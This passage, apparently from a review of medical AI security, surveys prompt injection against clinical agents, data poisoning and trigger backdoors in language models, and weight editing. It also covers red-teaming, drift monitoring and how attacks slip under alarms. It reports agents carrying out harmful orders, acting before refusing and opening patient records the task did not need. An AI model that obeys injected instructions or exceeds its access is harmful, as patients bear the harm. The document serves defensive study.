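The method has an important gap because it treats the findings as evidence. An attacker who invented a potassium result, and not just an opinion about one, could have it counted as support for the false diagnosis. To prevent this, software could take results directly from the laboratory system and ignore any that appear only in free text. Symptoms are recorded only in free text, so a clinician would have to ask the patient about them.

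Letting a model look things up is another defence against false statements. When Zhou and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources on a set of very hard questions, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. With search, the share for a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was still 40.7%. Many medical products already search trusted sources, so they may resist false notes better than the models tested without search in most of these experiments. But searching also brings in more outside text, which an attacker may have written.

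### Agents that use health records

Hostile text can lead an agent to order a drug as well as give a wrong answer. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 simulated workplaces in which agents can act without affecting anyone. They tested agents based on models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 3,876 attack tasks. After each attempt, software checked whether the harmful action had happened. The results combine 14 types of work, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in a hospital.

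In some of the tests, the user was the attacker. The most vulnerable agent, a program called OpenClaw running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, carried out 59.6% of these attacks. In a hospital, the attacker could be a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login who tells the agent to prescribe a drug the patient is allergic to. Hospital ordering software commonly raises its own allergy alert, which the agent would also have to get past.

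In other tests, the attacker hid instructions in material or tools that an innocent user's agent relied on. The most vulnerable agent in these tests, built with Google's development kit, carried out 55.7% of the attacks. Claude Code was the most resistant agent in the study, but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against it. Hostile text generally worked less well in emails and documents than in the descriptions of the agent's tools. A hospital that connects an agent to another company's software should therefore review the software's tool descriptions as carefully as the letters the agent will read.

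Some agents carried out the harmful action before refusing to do it. Chen and colleagues think this happens because those agents send several commands at once, without considering the effect of each. A hospital that counted refusals in the agent's replies would record these cases as successful defences, even though the order had already gone through.

Hospitals that check only an agent's replies will also miss unnecessary access to records. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) studies medical agents that open protected patient information without revealing it in their answers. Its tests include plain requests and false claims of authority or urgency, with 22,000 trials for each model and wording. To detect this access, a hospital would have to compare the log of opened records with what each task required.

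### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models seem better at ignoring hostile instructions, as the non-medical tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues suggested. But Chen and colleagues found much more vulnerability in agents based on recent models, probably in part because an automated attacker had first refined each attack against a stand-in agent.

In the surgical tests, misleading text in the input lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro from 74% to 26%, a loss of 48 percentage points, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 35. Zhang and colleagues found that the newer model's responses sometimes included a warning that the caption did not match the video, but more than half of its answers under the text attack were still wrong.

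There is less sign of progress on false statements. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions, at 83.5%, but a single false sentence reversed 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 was almost as accurate, at 81.3%, and changed only 36.1% of its correct answers. A hospital that chose between them on examination scores alone would pick the more easily misled model.

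Many current models can also spend more time reasoning before they answer, and this helped some and harmed others.

| Model | Correct answers reversed, with little or no reasoning | Correct answers reversed, with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.5% | 54.0% |

More reasoning raised Flash-Lite's accuracy on the original questions from 71.0% to 77.6%, but it also made a false sentence in a patient's notes much more likely to change the model's answer. A supplier that ran only its ordinary tests would see better results and could release the update without knowing about the added risk.

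## Whether poisoned data can corrupt medical AI

An update made in good faith can make a model easier to mislead, and an attacker can do the same on purpose by corrupting the data the model learns from. Researchers have used small amounts of poisoned text to make language models repeat false medical claims or misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, while barely changing the models' scores on standard tests. They had trained or adapted these models themselves, which made poisoning them much easier than poisoning a product that a hospital uses.

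### Where corruption can enter

Developers first train a language model on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The developer or a customer may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of a particular job. Many medical AI assistants also search a document store, such as a library of guidelines, each time they answer. Corrupt text in the store can change any answer based on it, but does not change the model itself.

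| Place | Who can reach it | How to undo the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish web pages that developers collect, and the developer's staff | Usually by training the model again |
| Fine-tuning data | The supplier's staff and contractors, and hospital staff whose records or feedback become examples | Fine-tune a clean copy again |
| Document store | People who can add documents, and the authors of any outside sources it takes in | Delete the document |

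*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, reports that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of a well-known collection of 400 million captioned web images. But an attacker who plants text on the web cannot easily target one hospital.

Fine-tuning data is less exposed, but many ordinary hospital jobs give access to it. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, 2026) list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators as staff with access. They point out that building a model in-house does not remove the danger, because the same employees supply its data.

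Patients contribute data too. Abtahi and colleagues imagine several hundred people booking appointments and telling doctors invented medical histories. Note-taking software would record these histories, and a later model might learn from them. They have low confidence in this scenario, which has no precedent.

### False articles in pretraining data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of text used to train language models. They replaced a small share of the text with AI-written articles containing false medical claims, then compared the resulting models with clean ones. In its summary of the study, NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, explains that an attacker could hide such articles in the invisible code of web pages, where software that collects training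 text would still find them. It also says the researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the paper describes an attack on the Pile.

In these reports, the smallest share of poisoned data is 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* says this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with false claims about vaccines, which took 2,000 articles. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7% of the model's answers were then harmful, compared with more than 10% when the share was ten times larger.

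The size of the change is less clear. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%. This could be a relative increase, from about 6.7% to 7%, or a much more serious increase of 4.8 percentage points, from about 2% to 7%. The review also describes the test prompts as adversarial, so people asking ordinary questions might see fewer harmful answers.

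The corrupted models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models. These tests consist largely of exam questions from all areas of medicine, so errors on one topic hardly affect the total. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions are about vaccines and the poisoned model gets five more of them wrong. Its score falls by half a percentage point, which is less than the test's sampling error of more than one point. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports a similar result for a clinical model poisoned on breast cancer, whose answers were extremely hard to distinguish from a clean model's by standard measures.

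Alber and colleagues had more success checking the answers. Their software compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its precision, the share of flagged content that was harmful, was 81.3% according to the review and about 80% based on the paper's combined score, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

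In a hospital, where most answers are harmless, a much higher proportion of the software's flags would probably be false alarms. If half of the test answers were harmful, the software must have wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 100 of 10,000 hospital answers were harmful, it would catch about 92 of them and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. It would be more practical to check only answers that recommend a treatment.

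### A fixed number of documents

Researchers studying poisoned pretraining had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

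Researchers trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, but only 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the attacker would have needed far more documents for the largest model:

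0.0035% × 260 billion ÷ 1,680 ≈ 5,400 documents

Measuring poisoned data as a percentage can therefore make an attack look harder than it is. If a developer doubles its clean data, the poisoned percentage roughly halves, but the attacker still needs about the same number of documents. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) had already reported that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, even when the poisoned percentage stays the same.

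Getting 250 documents into a collection of web text seems feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. But their experiment is weak evidence that poisoning can make a model give harmful medical advice, because their backdoor made models produce gibberish. A doctor would notice gibberish at once but could easily miss a wrong dose in fluent prose. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

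Planting false medical claims may also take more documents than planting a trigger. An unusual trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on that text does not counteract it. Clean text does contain true claims about vaccines, which can counteract false ones, and a larger training set contains more of them. Kowatek quotes an estimate from Alber and colleagues that poisoning the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. That estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. The true number of articles could be much lower, but it cannot be determined from the gibberish experiment.

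### Poisoned fine-tuning

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US National Library of Medicine, attacked models in two ways. They first used prompts that told the models to discourage vaccination, suggest dangerous drug combinations or recommend unnecessary scans. They then fine-tuned models on the harmful answers, which built in the same behaviour. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation when given real patients' notes.

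| Model and treatment | Vaccine | Dangerous drug combination | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 88.1% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o, hostile prompt | 6.5% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, clean fine-tuning | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, poisoned fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unaltered | 99.5% | 3.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, hostile prompt | 2.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% |
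| Llama 3.3 70B, clean fine-tuning | 100.0% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned fine-tuning | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Both attacks worked about equally well, but a hospital could more easily find a hostile prompt, which is readable text that an engineer can delete. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the prompt looks normal and the fault is in the model's parameters. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), an earlier version of the study, describes manipulated answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

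The fine-tuning attack needed a lot of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays they levelled off only when about 75% of the data was poisoned. A dishonest supplier could poison that much data, unlike a clerk who can alter only a few records.

Souly and colleagues seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the percentage, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The trigger probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues were changing the model's recommendations for patients in general, so every clean example of the same task counteracted the poisoned ones.

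Examination scores again did little to reveal the poisoning. GPT-4o fine-tuned on dangerous drug combinations scored 80.2% on one medical test, compared with 80.8% for the version fine-tuned on clean data. On another test the scores were 61.2% and 67.7%, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. But a hospital that buys a poisoned model has no clean version to compare it with, so it could not tell from a score of 61.2% that the model was poisoned.

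Random corruption of a risk score's training data does much less damage. *SoK* (2024) randomly reversed some of the labels in hospital records, then trained six kinds of model on them to predict disease. With 10% of labels reversed, one model became nearly 10% less accurate and the other five barely changed.

That result may be less reassuring than it looks. One of the models was 88.5% accurate with 10% of the labels reversed and 11.5% accurate with half of them reversed. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model predicted the same outcome for every patient in the first case and the opposite outcome for every patient in the second. Such a model would seem to resist poisoning only because it had learned almost nothing from the records.

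### Editing a finished model

An attacker with access to the model file can corrupt a medical AI without changing its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted false medical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. One of these false facts was a maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) that was twice the correct one.

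The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false statements. The altered models tended to repeat the falsehood even in answer to reworded questions, while their scores on a general measure of language ability stayed the same. In another test, edits based on questions from the US medical licensing examination changed 36% of the answers from a small Llama 3 model.

These models are now old, but the way people share open models makes this attack possible. A research group may download a model from a public repository, adapt it and upload the new version. A hospital that picks a version described as suitable for medicine may know little about who uploaded it.

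### The claim about 100 to 500 samples

Articles on medical AI security often repeat the claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a healthcare AI system, whatever the size of its training data. Abtahi and colleagues make this claim in their 2026 paper and attribute it to "multiple empirical studies". They reviewed 41 earlier studies and applied the results to eight hypothetical scenarios, but ran no attacks themselves.

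The five papers the review cites for the figure are general research on machine learning. One is the study by Souly and colleagues, in which 100 documents were not enough to poison pretraining. A table in the review lists "clinical documentation and diagnosis" as the application for one set of results, but those results came from tests on standard language datasets.

Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are uncertain. They rate none of the eight as high confidence, a rating they reserve for scenarios that healthcare studies directly support. They use expert judgement to estimate how long an attack would go unnoticed, often 6 to 12 months.

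A few hundred poisoned samples may well be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a medical model, since that number has been enough in other fields. But this is a reasonable guess, and hospitals should not treat it as a measured threshold for medical AI.

### Poisoned document stores

An attack on a document store can work with very few documents, because the software passes only a handful of passages to the model for each question. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a general, non-medical experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which five hostile documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. For such an attack to work, the software has to select the hostile text and the text then has to mislead the model:

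chance of success = chance of selection × chance of misleading the model once selected

The medical experiment by Lee, Jang and Choi supplied the hostile document every time, so it measured only the second of these chances. It found rates of severe harm between 2% and 64%, which would fall to between 1% and 32% if a hospital's search software selected the document half the time. The true chance of selection depends on the library and on how well the attacker can predict the wording of a question.

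Outsiders have almost no way to add documents to a small library of approved guidelines with a single editor, although the editor could still add an outdated one by mistake. If an assistant searches the open web, anyone can publish a page that it might retrieve. An attacker who needs five documents per question would need 500 to influence 100 questions, and an editor would be much more likely to notice that many.

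Hospitals have more control over this kind of poisoning than over the other two. They can delete a false document without waiting for the supplier to retrain the model. If the software logs which passages it used for each answer, staff can also find the patients whose care the document may have affected.

### What the defences can catch

Provenance records list where each document or training example came from and who changed it. Once someone discovers a bad source, the developer can use them to remove everything that came from it, though they do not prevent poisoning. They are more useful for fine-tuning data and document stores than for web text, where the source may be only an address with no identifiable author. A hospital that buys a model depends on the supplier to disclose the records.

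A hospital can check a model's file hash, the kind of fingerprint already proposed for scans, to confirm that the model is identical to the one the supplier published. This would reveal an edit like the one Han, Nebelung and colleagues made if someone altered the file on its way to the hospital. But neither a hash nor a digital signature can show that the published model was clean, and someone who uploads an edited model can publish a matching hash with it. The hospital should therefore get the hash directly from the original developer.

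Data screening works best on small collections. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, calls expert screening of pretraining data impractical and prohibitively expensive. One person reading 300 tokens a minute would need almost 2,800 working years to read 100 billion tokens. Screening a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, at two minutes each, would take one person just over four weeks.

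Hospitals that pool data should also screen their own share before sending it. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 samples, with 250 poisoned samples all coming from one institution. These make up 0.025% of the pooled data but 1.25% of that institution's share. A random check of 200 samples from that institution would include at least one poisoned sample about 92% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same check on the pooled data. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, which is difficult if the attacker has kept the labels correct.

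Developers can also check a model's weights for signs of poisoning. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on poisoned examples changed the weights more than fine-tuning on clean ones. Shrinking the largest values reduced the attack's success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but it helped less with tasks that were easier to attack. A hospital that uses a model only through the supplier's online service cannot make this check because it has no access to the weights.

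Checks on a model's output do not require access to its weights. Besides the knowledge graph, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models on the same case and having staff investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. They have not tested this and acknowledge that they do not know how many false alarms it would cause. It should work best when the poisoned data reached only one supplier, because models trained on the same false web pages could all give the same wrong answer.

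## Whether testing, monitoring and clinical review stop attacks

Staff who investigate disagreements between models may find a poisoned one, but patients may already have received its advice. A hospital can find a weakness, detect an attack or prevent harm without doing the other two. For example, a red team may find a weakness that nobody fixes. A filter may flag an attack after a nurse has given the wrong drug. A doctor may protect a patient by ignoring a false summary and never learn that somebody planted it.

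### How a medical red team works

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 80 participants, including clinicians, students and technical professionals. The organisers, most of them from Stanford University, seated at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table. They gave the teams invented patient notes and asked them to look for unsafe advice, leaks of private information, factual errors and bias.

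Each team wrote difficult questions based on realistic medical work, put them to the model, recorded the settings and graded the answers. Two medical students then checked every answer, and a third settled any disagreement.

The exercise produced 376 prompts, which the organisers ran on four versions of ChatGPT. Of the 1,504 answers, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate, and about half of those contained factual errors. Indirect requests were especially good at exposing problems. For example, the models said it was not acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but when asked to draft a letter with a patient's diagnosis for the doctor to leave in the lobby of the patient's workplace, they wrote it without a warning.

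The organisers told participants not to use hostile commands that would never occur in real care. The 20.1% figure therefore measures how the models handled hard but ordinary requests, and is weak evidence of how they would handle an attacker.

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing manipulation. Three clinicians prepared 1,500 scenarios, and the researchers tested 11 models on a random 690 of them. They altered scenarios by changing the wording or the patient's background, removing context or adding conflicting details. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, and people checked about a tenth of them, including every high-risk case. The table shows four of the models.

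| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had a much better average than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it failed at least one scenario completely, which GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A hospital that compared only the averages would miss that failure. The lowest of 690 scores depends heavily on which scenarios were sampled, so it is a poor way to rank models. It is more useful for identifying a case that somebody should examine.

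The human checks also showed that GPT-5, which graded the answers, tended to score them too highly when they sounded kind but left out a necessary safety step, for example in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI.

### What 300 clean tests prove

A supplier may report that its referral tool passed 300 tests without a failure. If the testers drew the letters at random from those the hospital receives, the result puts a limit on the failure rate, *p*. The chance of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and the 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

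(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The hospital can be 95% confident that the tool fails on fewer than about 1% of such letters. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 letters.

This limit does not apply to attackers, because they do not choose letters at random. Suppose one in 10,000 possible letters would fool the tool. A random test of 300 letters would have only a 3% chance of including one. But an attacker who finds such a letter can send it repeatedly, and the tool may then fail on close to 100% of the attacker's letters, even though it fails on only 0.01% of ordinary ones.

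Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, measured how much an adaptive attacker affects models' answers to medical exam questions. Sixteen models answered a median of 86% of the unaltered questions correctly. The researchers then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let attacking software alter them over up to five rounds. After each reply, the software chose its next change from six kinds, such as adding a distracting story or an impossible measurement.

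On average, 94% of the correct answers became wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, lost 69% of its correct answers. When three of the six changes were tried on a set of more realistic, open-ended health questions, the six models that had done best on that set each failed more than 70% of the time.

These rates probably overstate the danger from a single faxed letter. Some of the changes reversed the exam question or added wrong options, which makes it harder for anyone. The software also received every reply and could adjust, as someone typing to a patient chatbot can, whereas the sender of a fax usually doesn't see the replies.

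If skilled testers attack a tool 300 times and fail every time, the 1% limit still does not apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of what others will try. The result shows only that these testers did not succeed with the time and access they had. A hospital reading a report of such tests should check how many hours the testers spent, whether they saw the tool's replies and whether they changed their approach after each failure.

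### What an update does to a test result

A test result applies only to the version tested. In the exercise that Chang, Farah and colleagues organised, GPT-3.5 answered 279 of the 376 prompts appropriately. For 81 of those 279 prompts, at least one of the three later versions gave an inappropriate answer. That is 29% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had handled well, or 21.5% of all prompts, which is the figure the researchers report.

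Updates also fixed problems. Of the 97 prompts that GPT-3.5 had failed, 85 got an appropriate answer from at least one later version. Some of the changes in both directions were probably due to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and each version answered each prompt only once. Running every prompt several times on each version would separate the effect of the update from chance.

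A hospital that has run 300 tests without a failure can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit no longer applies after an update until somebody repeats the tests. Reusing the saved test letters will show whether the new version fails where the old one succeeded. But a supplier that has seen those letters may have adjusted the model to pass them, so testers also need new letters that they keep secret from the supplier.

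A supplier that hosts its model online can change it without the hospital noticing. One inexpensive precaution is to run the same 20 invented letters through the tool every night and compare the summaries with earlier ones. A sudden change in many summaries would suggest that the supplier has changed the model and that the old test result no longer applies.

### Watching for drift

The nightly check is a simple form of monitoring. Drift detection applies the same idea to real cases by comparing recent inputs and outputs with those from a period when the hospital knew the system worked well.

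For example, software that looks for bleeding on head scans might flag 12% of scans during validation. If the hospital takes 1,000 such scans a week, the weekly figure will usually vary by chance between about 10% and 14%. The monitoring software raises an alarm when the figure falls outside that range. It can also check inputs this way, such as the average brightness of the scans or the proportion of patients over 70.

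An alarm shows that the monitored figures have changed but not why, because a new scanner, a flu outbreak and an attack can all change them. An attacker might also stay below the alarm threshold by making small changes over many months, especially if the hospital keeps updating its reference period to match recent data.

Monitoring accuracy is more direct, but it requires knowing the correct answers. A radiologist's report can provide the answer for a head scan within hours, but there may never be a record of how urgent a referral really was.

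Even with perfect answers, an average can hide a serious attack. Consider a system that is right in 90% of cases. Someone attacks 20 of its next 10,000 cases and succeeds every time. The system would have been wrong about two of those cases anyway, so the attack adds 18 errors:

fall in accuracy = 18 ÷ 10,000 = 0.18 percentage points

standard error = √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.30 percentage points

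The standard error is the typical size of random variation in measured accuracy. Here it is larger than the effect of the attack, so a month with 20 attacked patients looks like an ordinary month. The attacker could target about 67 patients before the fall in accuracy equalled two standard errors, a common threshold for an alarm.

The hospital is more likely to notice the attacks if it breaks accuracy down by source. If the 10,000 cases came from 50 referring practices with 200 each, and all 20 attacks came through one practice, accuracy for that practice would fall from 90% to 81%. The standard error for one practice is about 2.1 points, so the fall would stand out. But if the hospital checked all 50 practices with a threshold of two standard errors, it would flag about one practice by chance in every round of checks.

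### Filters and false alarms

Input filters look for hidden text or sentences that resemble commands. Researchers have also developed filters for images, and *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* compares methods of detecting altered cancer scans.

As with the detector for altered pathology images, most of a filter's alarms may be false because attacks are so rare. Take a hospital that receives 100,000 documents, 10 of them hostile, and has a filter that catches 95% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

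real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If each took two minutes to check, staff would spend about 34 hours finding nine or ten hostile documents. After dozens of false alarms, they might well stop looking carefully. The filter would have to flag only about one harmless document in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real.

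The hospital can improve these odds by filtering only the documents that outsiders can most easily send. If 5,000 of the 100,000 documents came from unverified senders, and these included all 10 hostile documents, the filter would raise about 50 false alarms, and roughly one alarm in six would be real.

The hospital's response to an alarm also matters. Investigating 1,000 flagged documents is expensive, but the software could instead send them to a clerk to read without the AI. The hospital would lose the tool's help with 1% of its documents, which seems acceptable, and it could prevent most of the attacks without establishing which alarms were real.

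The catch rate would probably be lower than 95% against an attacker who could see which letters got through and reword the rest.

### What monitoring can do

Query logs record who sent each input, when, and what the system returned. They are most likely to expose an attacker who has to experiment with many inputs. If one account submits 900 nearly identical images in an afternoon, a query limit can stop it, and staff can look at the images.

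A hospital's log is much less likely to reveal an attacker who practises elsewhere. Someone who perfects a hostile letter on an openly available model and faxes it once leaves a single ordinary entry. If the product is hosted, the supplier may hold the most useful records, because only the supplier can see similar letters arriving at several hospitals.

Repetition makes an attack easier to catch. If a clerk has a 20% chance of noticing each false summary, a single attack will probably succeed. If someone sends ten, and the clerk's chance is the same each time, the clerk has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of noticing at least one. Crude attacks are even easier to catch, since a model that suddenly writes gibberish or marks every referral as urgent will soon trigger an alarm.

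Logs also help a hospital limit the harm after it discovers an attack. If a poisoned update harmed two patients a week, stopping it after one month instead of six would reduce the number of patients harmed from about 52 to about 9.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

If an attack passes the tests and filters, the clinician who reads the output may be the last person able to stop it. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested both a model and the people who might catch its mistakes.

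The researchers used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women to build a model to detect breast cancer. As in the experiment with CT scans, they trained one generative network to add signs of cancer and another to remove them. Of the 363 test images the model had classified correctly, it misclassified 251 (69.1%) after the alterations. These included 42 of the 44 images with signs of cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with signs added.

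Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, without knowing how many were fake. They labelled each image real, fake or impossible to judge. They then studied 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between the two, before judging another 440 images. The table shows how often they were right before and after this training.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised, before | Fakes recognised, after | Real images recognised, before | Real images recognised, after |
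|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years recognised more fakes after the training but also rejected more real images, so her overall accuracy barely changed. She seems to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling the two apart. The least experienced radiologist got worse at recognising fakes. Better training might work, since in this session the radiologists only looked at examples, without any explanation.

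Even the best result would mean false alarms in a hospital. Before the training, the radiologist with seven years' experience wrongly judged 6% of real images to be fake. At that rate, she would doubt about 600 of every 10,000 genuine mammograms, even if the hospital had no altered ones.

The radiologists did not make diagnoses, so the study does not measure how many patients they would have protected. A radiologist might accept an altered image as real and still reach the right diagnosis from an earlier mammogram or the patient's notes. Radiologists at work might also detect fewer altered images than these readers did, because the readers knew that some images might be fake and a radiologist at work has no particular reason to suspect it.

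A newer experiment indicates how much that suspicion matters. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them made entirely by AI. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% spontaneously noticed AI-generated images. Once they knew some were fake, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Years of experience made no difference.

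### Whether doctors correct wrong AI advice

Most attacks described so far make the AI's output wrong but leave the original scan or letter looking unchanged to a human. A doctor can then compare the two, but she may not trust her own reading over the computer's because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, though the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

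| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In a real attack, wrong suggestions would probably be much rarer than 12 in 40, so doctors would have even more reason to trust the system.

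*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among radiologists in training. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while accuracy stayed steady among trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation.

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked on six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive error-free suggestions and others to receive suggestions with serious mistakes planted in them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, and doctors who received the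 flawed ones did significantly worse. Because the mistakes were planted, the trial is a fairly good stand-in for a successful prompt injection, though the doctors were not treating real patients.

Most randomised trials in this field have used written cases or structured tasks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* instead tested software that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information in a simulated consultation. The researchers reported a sign of overreliance. But a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have reached the same conclusion without it, so such trials need a comparison group that does not see the suggestion.

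Doctors may also be slow to learn from a system's errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted by how well they would respond to treatment. The treatment results gave them enough information to discover the mistake. According to the paper's subtitle, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions".

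### Why more suspicion is not enough

The AI's advice is often better than doctors' first impressions, so it would be a mistake to tell them simply to distrust it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, each time giving their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

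When the clinicians disagreed with the AI but accepted its advice, their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time, compared with only 32% when they rejected it. Clinicians therefore have good reason to follow such a tool, and an attacker can exploit that habit.

The study's counts also allow a rough estimate of how often clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis after a wrong AI recommendation. They abandoned it in 13 cases and kept it in between 19 and 33, so they changed to a wrong answer roughly a third of the time. This looks better than the results for the mammogram readers, perhaps because the clinicians had committed to a diagnosis first, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

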